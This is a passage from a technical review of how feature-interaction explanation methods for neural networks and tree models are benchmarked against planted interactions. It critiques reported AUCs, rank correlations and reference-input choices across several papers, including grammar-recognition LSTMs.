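Adding univariate networks raised the AUC on F4 from 0.85 to 0.996 but lowered it on F6 from 0.98 to 0.70, even though the detector used the same formula throughout.

Tsang and colleagues attribute the improvement on F4 to its main effects, which a plain network can turn into false interactions with other features. This cannot be the whole explanation, because F3 has the same separate main effects in features 9 and 10, and the plain network scored 0.999 on it. F4 differs from F3 only in the added term (x₁x₄)². With inputs between −1 and 1, five sevenths of this term's variance comes from main effects, so it probably caused the plain network's lower score on F4.

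The drop in average AUC to 0.85 is too large to come from missing the new pair (1, 4) alone. F4 has ten true pairs, so if (1, 4) ranked below every null pair and the other nine ranked above them all, the AUC would still be 0.90. Other true pairs must also have ranked below some null pairs, as we would expect if units that learned the curves of features 1 and 4 also had sizeable weights from other features.

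On F6, the univariate networks learned too much, because they fitted √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²) with three separate parabolas. Tsang and colleagues point out that when x₁₀ is 1 and x₈ and x₉ are small, this term is roughly 1 + ½x₈² + ½x₉², which has no interaction.

The approximation is worst near the origin. When features 8 and 9 change from 0 to 1, their four-term difference is 1.414 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −0.586 if x₁₀ is 0, but only 1.732 − 1.414 − 1.414 + 1 = −0.096 if x₁₀ is 1. The interaction is therefore substantial in a small part of the input space and weak elsewhere.

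The detector gave the three pairs among features 8, 9 and 10 weak or negligible scores. If the other five true pairs ranked perfectly, an AUC of 0.70 means that these three ranked below about 80 per cent of the null pairs on average. The low scores count as a failure of recovery, but they are largely faithful to a network that represents the term as three separate curves, and a better detector could not have found an interaction that the network had not learned.

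### A detector based on topology

*Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measures how long a set of features stays connected to the output as weaker connections are added. Its method, Persistence Interaction Detection, takes the absolute value of every weight and divides it by the largest in the network. It then lowers a threshold to add connections from strongest to weakest. A set of features is born at the threshold where connections through a unit first link all of them to the output, and it dies at the threshold where another feature joins. Its persistence is the difference between the two thresholds.

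The unit in the earlier example has weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 from features 3, 4 and 1. Suppose its connection to the output has weight 1. Feature 3 connects at a threshold of 0.8 and feature 4 at 0.7, so the set {3, 4} is born at 0.7. It dies at 0.1, when feature 1 joins, so its persistence is 0.6. Neural Interaction Detection gives the pair 0.7 because it does not subtract the weight of the next feature. In the experiments, Liu and colleagues squared each set's persistence and added the squares over the first-layer units. A pair's score is the total for all sets that contain it.

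On the same plain networks, the topological method had an average AUC of 0.957, compared with 0.951 for Neural Interaction Detection. The topological method scored higher on seven functions, tied on two and scored lower on F10. Its largest gain, 0.028 on F2, was smaller than the spread between trials, so the advantage is small at best.

Training the networks differently raised Neural Interaction Detection's scores by several times the difference between the two detectors. When Liu and colleagues used the 2017 study's layer sizes but a fixed penalty strength, the method's average rose from 0.92 to 0.951, and its score on F9 rose from 0.83 to 0.968.

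Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much small weight changes can alter an interaction's score. The limit is loose. With 140 units in the first layer, it allows a change of 1.68 when no rescaled weight moves by more than 0.001, while the persistence of a set at one unit can't exceed 1. Stability under small changes also doesn't ensure that a detector is faithful.

Different weights can produce the same function. Halving the weights into a ReLU unit and doubling the weight out of it, for instance, leaves the output unchanged. Neural Interaction Detection still scores the pair in the example at 2 × 0.35 = 0.7. The topological method divides by the largest weight, which is now 2, so the incoming weights shrink to 0.2, 0.175 and 0.025, and the pair's persistence falls from 0.6 to 0.15. The L1 penalty probably limits this problem in practice because it favours a balance between incoming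 and outgoing weights.

### Similar accuracy, different interactions

Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with an L1 penalty ten times as strong. The average AUC of Neural Interaction Detection fell from 0.951 to 0.876. On F6, its AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.740, and that of the topological method fell from 1.0 to 0.769. Changing the number and size of the layers made little difference to either method.

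These plain networks had no univariate parts, but on F6 they made the same substitution as the networks that did. Liu and colleagues inspected the first-layer units with large weights from features 8, 9 or 10 and found that each responded mainly to one of the three, so the strongly penalized networks had learned the term as separate curves.

Their accuracy was similar but not equal. The mean squared error on test data stayed below 0.003 with the weaker penalty and below 0.01 with the stronger one. Both limits cover all ten functions, so they do not show how much accuracy the networks lost on F6. Liu and colleagues conclude that detectors generally do better when the network predicts better. This makes sense, but the relationship is too loose for a low prediction error to prove that a network has learned the planted interactions.

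Two networks trained on F6 could be almost equally accurate even if one contains three true pairs that the other lacks. With independent inputs between −1 and 1, the variance of √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²) is about 0.077 by numerical integration, and only 3 per cent of it, or 0.0024, comes from interaction. A network that replaced this term with the best sum of three single-variable curves, and learned the rest of F6 perfectly, would therefore have a mean squared error of 0.0024. That is below the limit of 0.003 that the more successful networks met, and only about 0.02 per cent of the variance of F6, most of which comes from the two exponential terms.

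Rare interactions are just as easy to miss. A logical AND of ten inputs is true in one case out of 1,024 if each input is true half the time. With outputs of 1 for true and −1 for false, a model that always outputs −1 has a mean squared error of only 0.004. This model has no interactions, although the planted rule depends on all ten inputs together.

Models with almost the same predictions may also differ in how they reach them, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. To keep such differences from distorting a detector's score, researchers can specify the model by hand or take the ground truth from the trained model itself.

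### Networks built by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks directly so that each computes a chosen rule exactly. They argue that, because of the Rashomon effect, ground truth derived from synthetic data is trustworthy only with models built this way. Their benchmark scores single-feature attributions, not interaction values, but several of its networks contain planted interactions.

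In one function with a planted interaction, the weight of a numeric feature x depends on a yes-or-no feature c. Suppose the weight is 1 if c is 0 and 3 if c is 1. At x = 1 and c = 1, with a zero reference, the four-term difference is 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2. The hand-built network computes this rule exactly, so a wrong explanation cannot come from imperfect training.

A measured error can still come from a disputed definition of the correct attribution. Lee and colleagues define it by setting x to zero first, then c. Setting x to zero lowers the output from 3 to 0, so x gets 3 and c gets nothing. Shapley values divide the interaction of 2 equally, so x gets 2 and c gets 1. In the benchmark, a sampling method for Shapley values had a mean squared error of 0.073 on hand-built networks of this kind and 0.074 on trained ones. These nearly equal errors probably reflect the difference in definition rather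 than mistakes by the method.

Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope of the output along a straight line from the reference input, had no error on the hand-built networks but an error of 0.084 on the trained ones. The trained networks were imperfect, but the error probably also arises because the line passes through values of c between 0 and 1, which never occur in the data. If the weight of x rises steadily from 1 to 3 along the line, Integrated Gradients gives x a value of 2 and c a value of 1, the same as Shapley values. The hand-built network probably switches abruptly between the two weights. Two networks may therefore produce the same output for every input that can occur and still get different explanations.

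The wiring of a hand-built network can also make a task unusually hard. When one feature cancelled another, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built networks but 0.060 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that the hand-built design reduces the slope to zero at the units involved, while training spreads the same behaviour over many units. They acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones.

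Exact networks are good at exposing software errors. On a network in which some inputs have no effect, the method DeepLIFT should give those inputs zero, but its implementation in Captum, a widely used library, had an average error of 62.9. With a trained network, this error could easily have been blamed on the model. Lee and colleagues traced it to a normalization step applied in the wrong place, and it disappeared when they corrected the step.

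### Intervening on the fitted model

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the trained model and calculate the ground truth from its outputs. The importance of an input part is the model's output for the full input minus its output when that part is missing. In their image experiments, the inputs are silhouettes of artificial birds, and the parts include beaks, wings and tails. The training data also contain birds with one or more parts removed, so the model has learned to handle such inputs.

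This ground truth describes what the model does rather than what it should have learned, so explanations can be checked even when the model is inaccurate. For example, in a version of the task that converts the birds' outlines into time series, the model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.63.

However, removing one part at a time does not reveal interactions. For example, at an input of ones, setting either feature to zero lowers both 5x₃x₄ and 5x₃ + 5x₄ by 5, so the two functions have identical single-feature importances. Distinguishing them requires removing both features together. The four-term difference is 5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 5 for the product and 10 − 5 − 5 + 0 = 0 for the sum.

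The size of the intervention also matters. For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues divide each feature's range into 100 steps and lower one feature by a single step. The resulting change in output is almost equal to the slope times the step size. This gives an explainer that reports the slope an advantage, and it came first with a similarity of 0.98 to the ground truth, where 1 is perfect. Integrated Gradients scored 0.64 and KernelSHAP, a Shapley-based method, scored 0.60, but both compare the input with a distant reference of zero, so they measure the effect of a different change.

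Such small steps would be unsuitable for measuring interactions. A ReLU network is linear between its bends, so the four-term difference in its output, before conversion to a probability, is zero unless a step crosses a bend. This is true even if the features interact strongly over a larger range. Removing whole parts avoids this problem. The bird data would suit this approach because some training images already lack several parts, so removing two at once would not give the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

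## Testing interaction values for single predictions

An interaction index has to get the size and sign right for each input, whereas a detector can give the same answer for every input and still be right about the dataset. For the interaction 5x₃x₄, with features that range from −1 to 1 and a zero reference, the correct value is 2 when x₃ is 0.8 and x₄ is 0.5, and −2 when x₄ is −0.5 instead. A method that returned 5 for both inputs would still rank the pair (3, 4) first, but both values would be wrong.

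The experimenter also needs a true value for every input, which depends on the index and the reference input.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced Integrated Hessians, an early method for finding pairwise interaction values in any neural network. It applies Integrated Gradients twice. The first application gives feature i a score, and the second measures how much feature j contributes to that score. For two different features and a reference input r, the value is

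Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − rᵢ)(xⱼ − rⱼ) · ∫∫ αβ · fᵢⱼ(r + αβ(x − r)) dα dβ

where fᵢⱼ is the mixed second derivative and α and β run from 0 to 1. Because this derivative is zero in a ReLU network, Janizek and colleagues first replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, without retraining. The network they explain is therefore a slightly altered copy of the one they trained.

For a product c·xᵢxⱼ, the mixed second derivative is c and the double integral of αβ is ¼. Γᵢⱼ and Γⱼᵢ are therefore each a quarter of the four-term difference, and the other half goes to the two features' main effects. For 5x₃x₄ at an input of ones, Γ₃₄ and Γ₄₃ are each 1.25, while the four-term difference is 5. Both results are correct by their own definitions, but a test that compared their sizes directly would mark one of them wrong.

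Janizek and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing rankings. They drew five independent features from a standard normal distribution and planted all ten pairs, with coefficients that shrink from 10 to 1 and vary in sign:

y = 10x₁x₂ − 9x₁x₃ + 8x₁x₄ + … − x₄x₅

A second dataset used maxima and minima instead of products. The trained networks explained more than 99 per cent of the variance on both datasets. The table gives the rank correlation with the planted interactions, first for the average size of each pair's values over the dataset and then for the values at single inputs. Contextual decomposition, one of the competing methods, splits the signal in each layer into a part due to the chosen features and a remainder.

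| Method | Products, dataset | Products, single inputs | Max/min, dataset | Max/min, single inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Second derivative at the input | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.855 | – | 0.878 | – |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.794 | 0.002 | −0.285 | 0.000 |

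The second derivative is the method that returns 5 everywhere, because for a planted product it equals the coefficient at every input. It therefore ranks the pairs perfectly over the dataset but has almost no relation to their interaction values at single inputs. Multiplying it by both feature values would have fixed this.

The low scores for maxima and minima need a different explanation, because the Shapley interaction index also got only 0.271. With five features, Janizek and colleagues could calculate that index exactly, and the network fitted the data closely, so the likely cause is the ground truth. If the true value is the whole planted term, it includes main effects, which for two standard normal features make up about 85 per cent of the variance of max(x₁, x₂). At (2, 1), for example, the maximum is 2, but its four-term difference with a zero reference is 2 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −1. An index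 that correctly gives −1 would then have the opposite sign to the supposed true value.

Janizek and colleagues also checked that the values depend on what the network has learned. When they gave the network random weights, or trained it on shuffled labels, the correlation between the new values and the original ones fell to zero. A method that ignored the network would fail this check, but a method that passes can still give wrong values.

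### Removing interactions and retraining

A second test by Janizek and colleagues adapts remove-and-retrain, a benchmark for single-feature explanations. In the original version, researchers erase the features that an explainer ranks highest for each input, train a new model on the altered data and measure the loss of accuracy. Erasing both features of a pair would not test an interaction ranking, because the loss also depends on each feature's main effect. In x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄, only features 3 and 4 interact, but erasing features 1 and 2 reduces accuracy far more because their main effects are larger.

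Janizek and colleagues therefore damaged the labels. They drew ten independent standard normal features and chose 20 of the 45 pairs. Each label is the sum of 20 terms a·g(xᵢ, xⱼ), with random coefficients that add up to 1. They ran the test with five choices of g:

- tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ)
- cos(xᵢ + xⱼ)
- xᵢxⱼ
- max(xᵢ, xⱼ)
- min(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A network with three layers of 64 ReLU units predicted the labels with a correlation above 0.99. Each interaction was removed by multiplying its term in the label by a random number from a standard normal distribution. After each removal, the network was retrained five times and its error was measured on held-out data. The error should rise fastest for the explainer that finds the largest terms first.

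The random multiplier averages zero, so a retrained network can do no better than predict the remaining terms. At best, its mean squared error is the average square of the removed terms. For 0.5x₁x₂ + 0.3x₁x₃, removing the first term adds 0.25 to the error and removing the second adds 0.09. Anyone who knows the formula can calculate these numbers without training a network. Retraining is useful on real data, where nobody knows how well the remaining features predict the erased ones, but here it mostly adds the difficulty of learning from damaged labels.

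The test also can't detect wrong signs, because a term and its negative turn into the same kind of noise. It again counts the whole planted term as the interaction. At (2, −1), for example, the maximum is 2 but the four-term difference is 2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 0, so an explainer that correctly reports no interaction does worse than one that reports a large interaction.

Janizek and colleagues claim in the main text that Integrated Hessians outperformed all existing methods on all five functions, but in the appendix they report a tie with a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, which fits the nearly equal rank correlations above. Integrated Hessians has a clearer advantage in speed. They estimated that the sampled index would take about 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each.

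### Eight functions, explained one input at a time

Oh tested interaction values on eight functions of eight features, most of them simple enough to work out by hand. The features are uniform between 0 and 1, and independent except in the last function.

| Scenario | Function | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄ | none |
| Pair | x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄ | (3,4) |
| Suppressor | 2x₁ − 5x₁x₂ + x₃ | (1,2) |
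| Two pairs | 3x₁x₂ − 3x₃x₄ + x₅ | (1,2), (3,4) |
| XOR | XOR of x₁ and x₂, plus 0.5x₃ | (1,2) |
| Three-way | 10x₁x₂x₃ | (1,2), (1,3), (2,3) |
| Conditional | 4x₁x₂ if x₅ > 0.5, otherwise x₁ | (1,2), (1,5), (2,5) |
| Correlated | as Pair, with x₁ and x₃ strongly correlated | (3,4) |

For each function, Oh drew 3,000 noisy training rows, explained 20 test inputs, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Oh applied every method to the true function and also to a random forest, an XGBoost model and a neural network. On the two tree models, Oh also calculated TreeSHAP interaction values, a Shapley-type index with an exact algorithm for trees.

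The table averages over the seven functions with interactions. Where the planted interactions are products, Oh could also compare each value with the analytic value, which is c multiplied by each feature's difference from its mean. The last column gives the largest value for a non-interacting pair, in standard deviations of the output.

| Model explained | Method | Precision at k | Correlation with analytic value | Correct sign | Largest null value |
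|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | Oh's method | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0 |
| True function | k-SII | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.976 | 0 |
| Random forest | Oh's method | 0.891 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.050 |
| Random forest | TreeSHAP | 0.906 | 0.983 | 0.998 | 0.041 |
| Random forest | k-SII | 0.944 | 0.964 | 0.978 | 0.033 |
| XGBoost | Oh's method | 0.911 | 0.969 | 0.990 | 0.046 |
| XGBoost | TreeSHAP | 0.912 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.036 |
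| XGBoost | k-SII | 0.943 | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.031 |
| Neural network | Oh's method | 0.856 | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.044 |
| Neural network | k-SII | 0.948 | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.022 |

On fitted models, k-SII is the most precise at picking out the interacting pairs, but it gets the sign wrong in 2 to 3 per cent of cases, more often than the other methods. It makes these errors on the true functions too, so the fitted models are not the cause. This may be because k-SII used 100 reference rows, while Oh's method used 200. When a feature's value is close to its mean, a small error in the estimated mean is enough to reverse the sign.

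Identifying the true pairs is harder for single inputs than for whole datasets. When Oh averaged the sizes of the values over inputs, all three methods ranked the true pairs first for every function and every model. Only the H-statistic, which gives no values for single inputs, failed at this task on XGBoost and the neural networks.

The conditional function's interactions depend on the input, which causes a problem for single predictions that dataset rankings do not have. If x₅ is 0.3, the function is just x₁ as long as x₅ keeps that value. Oh's method holds the other features at their actual values, so it correctly gives the pair (1, 2) zero. But the list of true pairs is the same for every input, so (1, 2) still counts as a true pair here and ties with the 25 null pairs, for an AUC of (2 + ½)/3 = 0.83. This happens for about half the inputs to the conditional function, which is one of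 seven functions, so the overall average falls to about 0.99. Oh reports 0.990 for this method on the true functions and 1.000 for k-SII, which also averages over other values of x₅ and so gives the pair a nonzero value.

On a fitted model, small errors in the null pairs can push (1, 2) out of the top three. Part of the lower precision of Oh's method therefore comes from marking a correct answer to a slightly different question as wrong. Oh attributes the gap to sampling noise, mainly in the conditional and two-pairs functions, and the noise probably accounts for more of the gap than the scoring does.

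The values also depend on which reference rows the explainer draws. With a random forest trained on the two-pairs function, Oh drew new rows ten times. The values of the true pairs had a standard deviation of 27 per cent of their mean for Oh's method and 31 per cent for k-SII. Oh counts this as an advantage for the new method, but if k-SII again used half as many rows, we would expect its values to vary about 1.4 times as much for that reason alone.

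Adding irrelevant features made little difference. Oh planted five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 features and checked how many of them each method ranked in its top five at each input. With ten features, k-SII found 83 per cent, TreeSHAP 80 per cent and Oh's method 73 per cent. With 100 features, the figures were 82, 84 and 76 per cent.

### The same value from AND and OR

An interaction value can be correct without showing how the features act together. Oh compares OR at an input where both features are high with AND at an input where only feature 1 is high. Both rules count a feature as high if it exceeds 0.5. A feature replaced using the reference input is high half the time.

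| Rule and input | Both from the input | Feature 1 only | Feature 2 only | Neither | Four-term difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both high | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25 |
| AND, only feature 1 high | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 |

Under OR, feature 1 adds nothing because feature 2 already makes the output 1, which Oh calls redundant. Under AND, feature 1 adds nothing because feature 2 keeps the output at 0, which Oh calls gated. The effect of feature 2 by itself distinguishes the two cases, since it raises the output by 0.25 under OR and lowers it by 0.25 under AND. Feature 1 has the same effects under both rules, adding 0.25 without feature 2 and nothing with it.

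Oh's method labels each feature by measuring its effect alone, its effect alongside the rest of the input, and the effect of the rest without it. When the rest weakens the feature's effect, the method labels the feature redundant if the rest supplies at least half of the lost effect by itself, and gated otherwise. Features with hardly any effect are labeled inactive. The other labels are standalone, amplified and reversed.

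Oh tested the labels against correct answers taken from the meaning of each function. For example, in 3x₁ with the condition that x₂ exceeds 0.5, feature 1 is amplified when x₂ is high and gated when x₂ is low. The table gives the share of correct labels, and its last column gives the range over the three kinds of fitted model.

| Method | Amplified | Gated | Redundant | Reversed | Standalone | Overall |
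|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh's method | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.86–0.88 |
| k-SII, values of feature 1 and the pair | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49–0.50 |
| k-SII, adding the total for all other features | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88–0.91 |
| k-SII, adding the partner's identity and sign | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91–0.94 |

Plain k-SII looks worse than it needs to because of the zeros. Half the test cases were gated or redundant, and the rule got all of them wrong, so it can't have been guessing between those two labels. A rule that called every weakened feature redundant would have got nearly all the redundant cases right and raised the overall score to about 0.74. Oh's method still scores higher than that, but the difference is much smaller than in the table.

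The third row is the fairest comparison because it uses the same kind of information as Oh's method. The sum of all the other features' k-SII values shows whether they push the output in the same direction as feature 1, so the partner does not have to be identified. With this sum included, k-SII is slightly more accurate than Oh's method. Making the same addition to TreeSHAP gives 0.80 to 0.81, because TreeSHAP then misses most reversed cases.

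Oh also reports that the labels agreed with the generating logic in 95 per cent of cases on fitted models. This figure measures consistency, because it compares the method's labels on a fitted model with its labels on the true function. It also depends on the smallest effect counted as relevant. Agreement was only 60 to 70 per cent when Oh set this threshold at 1 per cent of the output's standard deviation, but 97 per cent when the threshold was 20 per cent. The scores of 0.86 to 0.88 are better evidence that the labels are right.

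Oh concludes that the new method does not detect interactions more accurately than existing indices. Authors who test their own method have many chances to favour it, which makes this conclusion more credible. Oh presents the labels as the main contribution and shows that Shapley values can supply them too.

The check on real data is less informative. In a random forest that predicts medical charges, Oh found a correlation of 0.96 between smoking's effect alongside the other features and the change in the prediction when a person's smoking status is flipped. The first quantity equals the second multiplied by the share of non-smokers in the reference data if the person smokes, or by the share of smokers if they don't, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed.

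### When the test is only of the estimator

Computing an exact Shapley-type value requires the model's output for every subset of features. With 20 features, that is 1,048,576 outputs for one prediction. Researchers therefore estimate the value from a sample of subsets and test how close the estimate is to the exact value. These tests often report errors close to zero, but they are narrower than the tests above because they measure only the accuracy of the estimate.

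Suppose again that the planted function is x₁ + 2x₂ + 5x₃x₄ and the network computes x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃x₄ + 0.5x₁x₂. At an input of ones with a zero reference, the network's exact interaction values are 4 for x₃x₄ and 0.5 for x₁x₂. An estimator that returns 4.1 and 0.4 has a total squared error of 0.02, or about 0.1 per cent of the sum of the squared true values. Measured against the planted values of 5 and 0, the same estimates have an error of 3.9 per cent, because the network differs from the planted function.

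Thies and colleagues use this relative error to test ProxySHAP on 54 datasets. Their method fits a simple model, usually an ensemble of trees, to the outputs for the sampled subsets. It then calculates the index exactly on the trees and can add an estimated correction for the trees' errors. For problems with up to 25 features, they compute the exact values from all subsets. For larger problems, they use model types with faster exact algorithms. They also construct artificial problems by drawing the Möbius coefficients at random. No model has to learn these planted interactions, because the estimator gets the outputs for the subsets directly from the coefficients.

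ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error with both small and large samples. Many of the explained models were tree ensembles, which could favour a tree-based method like ProxySHAP, but Thies and colleagues report that the advantage also held for transformers, graph networks and the artificial problems.

The correction does not always help, because it removes the bias of the trees but adds random error. For sets of k features out of n, the bound on its variance grows like nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of sampled subsets. With 100 features, the bound is 100 times as large for triples as for pairs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for problems with fewer than 30 features.

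For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, exact interaction values were infeasible to compute because each example had about 60 to 72 image and text parts. Thies and colleagues instead added and deleted parts in the order given by the explanation and tracked the model's output. This is closer to a test of faithfulness because it checks the explanation against the model's behaviour. But it can't show whether each interaction value is correct, because different sets of values can produce the same order.

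Kim and Lee remove the estimation error. Their algorithm rearranges the closed formula for Faith-Shap into a chain of small tables, one per feature, which makes the calculation fast but still requires the output for every subset. Its results differ from direct calculation by at most 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. However, each output is an average over 100 sampled reference rows, so the index is exact only for those rows. Another sample would give different values, as in Oh's experiment.

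Kim and Lee also report that two sampling methods had typical errors of 0.15 to 0.40 with 10,000 evaluations, but sampling may not be the cause. One of the datasets has ten features and therefore only 1,024 subsets, so 10,000 evaluations are more than enough to cover them all. At explanation order four, both methods had an error of 0.39 on that dataset, and their errors were also equal on the other two datasets tested, at 0.02 and 0.03. Two different sampling schemes are unlikely to make equal errors by chance. Both were probably calculating something slightly different from Faith-Shap, such as another index.

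Faith-Shap is "faithful" only in the sense that it gives the best fit at the chosen order, and that fit can still be wrong. For three-bit exclusive or at order two, even Faith-Shap values computed without estimation error predict an output of 5/12 with one bit present and 7/12 with two, while the model gives ½ in both cases.

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) replaces the model with a surrogate that is linear in each feature, or in a transformed version of it, when the others stay fixed. To compute the interaction between two features, the method scales all the other features by a common factor t. The surrogate's output is then a polynomial in t, and each coefficient combines the terms for all subsets of one size. For a pair among 20 features, 76 evaluations of the surrogate give its exact Shapley interaction value.

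That value is exact for the surrogate. Heidari and colleagues prove that if the surrogate's output is within ε of the model's for every subset, a pair's value is within 4ε of the correct one, since each of the four terms can be off by ε. With ε = 0.1, the sign of a pair's value is certain only if its magnitude exceeds 0.4. Checking ε directly would require the model's output for every subset, which is the calculation the surrogate is meant to avoid. On real datasets, the method matched a full enumeration of subsets on the surrogate, which confirms the algorithm but does not measure ε.

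## Planted grammar rules and a comparison with a real language classifier

Grammars contain interactions too. In a string of brackets, a closing bracket is correct only if it has the same type as the opening bracket it closes, so the string's validity depends on the two together. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to recognize valid strings and checked which interaction methods recover the rules. They then ran several of the methods on a real language model that classifies English sentences.

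For each artificial language, Jumelet and Zuidema generated valid strings from a grammar and made invalid ones by changing a single symbol. The networks were LSTMs, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry information forward in a memory. In these networks the memory held only 20 numbers. After training on 80 per cent of the strings, the networks classified every string correctly, including the 20 per cent held back for testing. The researchers argue that a network can do this only by relying on the grammar. If so, the grammar's dependencies would also be the network's interactions, and a method that recovers them would be faithful.

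### Average relative rank

Jumelet and Zuidema score each method by the average relative rank of the true partners. For each symbol in a string, they sort its interaction values with the other symbols. The lowest value gets a relative rank of 0, the highest gets 1, and the rest are evenly spaced between them.

In the string ([]), the first bracket matches the fourth and the second matches the third. The table gives a worked example with made-up interaction values.

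| Bracket | Value with 1st | Value with 2nd | Value with 3rd | Value with 4th | Partner | Partner's relative rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | – | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4th | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.2 | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3rd | 1 |
| 3rd | 0.1 | 0.5 | – | 0.6 | 2nd | 0.5 |
| 4th | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | – | 1st | 1 |

The average is 3.5/4 = 0.875. Random values give about 0.5, whatever the length of the string. In a string of 20 symbols, a score of 0.9 means about two other symbols rank above the partner. As defined, the metric ranks signed values, so a strong negative interaction ranks below no interaction.

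### The identity rule

The simplest language consists of strings of a, b and c in which the first two symbols are the same. Changing one of these two makes the string invalid, as when aabcb becomes cabcb. The later symbols don't affect validity, so the first two form the only interacting pair.

Besides the two Shapley indices and Integrated Hessians, Jumelet and Zuidema tested simpler methods. Group Ablation is the network's output minus its output when both features are absent. Archipelago groups interacting features into sets, then scores each set by how much the output changes when only that set is present. The Hessian method squares the mixed second derivative and needs no reference input. It can work here because LSTMs are smooth, unlike ReLU networks.

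| Method | No reference | Zero | Valid strings | Invalid strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation | – | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | – | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | – | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor | – | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | – | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Hessian | 0.93 | – | – | – |
| Hessian times input | 0.66 | – | – | – |

The perfect scores of the Shapley indices are easy to check by hand. If one of the first two symbols comes from the input and the other from a random reference string, they match one time in three. The four-term difference is 1 − ⅓ − ⅓ + 1 = 4/3 with valid reference strings and 1 − ⅓ − ⅓ + 0 = ⅓ with invalid ones. Every other pair gets 0, so the true pair ranks first either way.

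Perfect accuracy is good evidence about the interactions in this language if the reference inputs are real strings. Any string of a, b and c is either valid or one change away from a valid string, so mixing an input with a reference string always gives the kind of string that the network learned to classify. A zero reference instead replaces the numbers that represent a symbol with zeros, which represent no symbol in the language, so the network's accuracy is not evidence about its output on such inputs.

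Integrated Hessians has a similar problem even with real reference strings, because its straight-line path passes through blends of two symbols. This may be why its score depends so much on the reference.

### Matching brackets

The second language has two types of bracket, which must be properly nested. The data contain 15,000 strings of up to 20 brackets. To make a string invalid, Jumelet and Zuidema change one bracket into any of the other three.

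The tests used eight kinds of reference input. One, the bracket swap, exchanges the two bracket types, so ( becomes [ and ) becomes ]. Others use whole strings, or draw replacements for the missing brackets from the training data. The most careful version draws only replacements that occur together with the remaining brackets.

| Reference input | Group Ablation | Archipelago | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Integrated Hessians |
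|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.684 | 0.466 | 0.555 | 0.583 | 0.591 |
| Bracket swap | 1.000 | 0.528 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.837 |
| Valid strings | 0.916 | 0.250 | 0.921 | 0.876 | 0.723 |
| Invalid strings | 0.884 | 0.554 | 0.895 | 0.820 | 0.665 |
| Independent brackets | 0.822 | – | 0.876 | 0.881 | – |
| Independent brackets, by position | 0.821 | – | 0.885 | 0.906 | – |
| Joint samples | 0.938 | – | 0.923 | 0.952 | – |
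| Joint samples that fit the rest | 0.956 | – | 0.989 | 0.991 | – |

The choice of reference matters more than the choice between Group Ablation and the Shapley indices. The Shapley interaction index is barely better than chance with a zero reference but perfect with the bracket swap. Archipelago scores at most 0.554. The Hessian scores 0.413, or 0.542 when multiplied by the input.

The swap works well because it changes a bracket's type but not its direction. A mixture of the original and swapped strings is therefore valid exactly when the two brackets in each pair are both original or both swapped. For a network that follows this rule on ([]), the Shapley interaction index is 4/3 between the first bracket and its partner, and 1/3 between the first bracket and each of the other two.

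Those thirds reflect real interactions. The string is valid only if both pairs match, so each bracket also interacts with those in the other pair. All six pairs among the four brackets are therefore true interactions under the non-additivity definition, and the test measures whether the two partner pairs have the highest values. This may also explain Archipelago's low scores, because its grouping step can merge all the interacting brackets into one set, which leaves nothing to rank.

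Jumelet and Zuidema note that the swap depends on the bracket task and has no obvious counterpart in natural language. Replacements that fit the remaining brackets do nearly as well as the swap and need no hand-made rule, but they are hard to generate for more complex data.

Group Ablation's perfect score can't come from its printed formula. Swapping both brackets of a matching pair leaves the string valid, so the output does not change and the pair gets 0. Swapping two brackets that don't match makes the string invalid, so they get 1. The formula therefore ranks matching pairs last, and the code must have reversed the order or used another formula.

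The scores are also too noisy to justify three decimal places. For Group Ablation and the Shapley indices, averaging the final values over many reference strings gives the same result as averaging the outputs first. The rows for valid strings and joint samples should therefore nearly agree if both draw on valid strings, but Shapley-Taylor scores 0.876 in one and 0.952 in the other. A difference of a few hundredths between methods may be due only to which strings were sampled.

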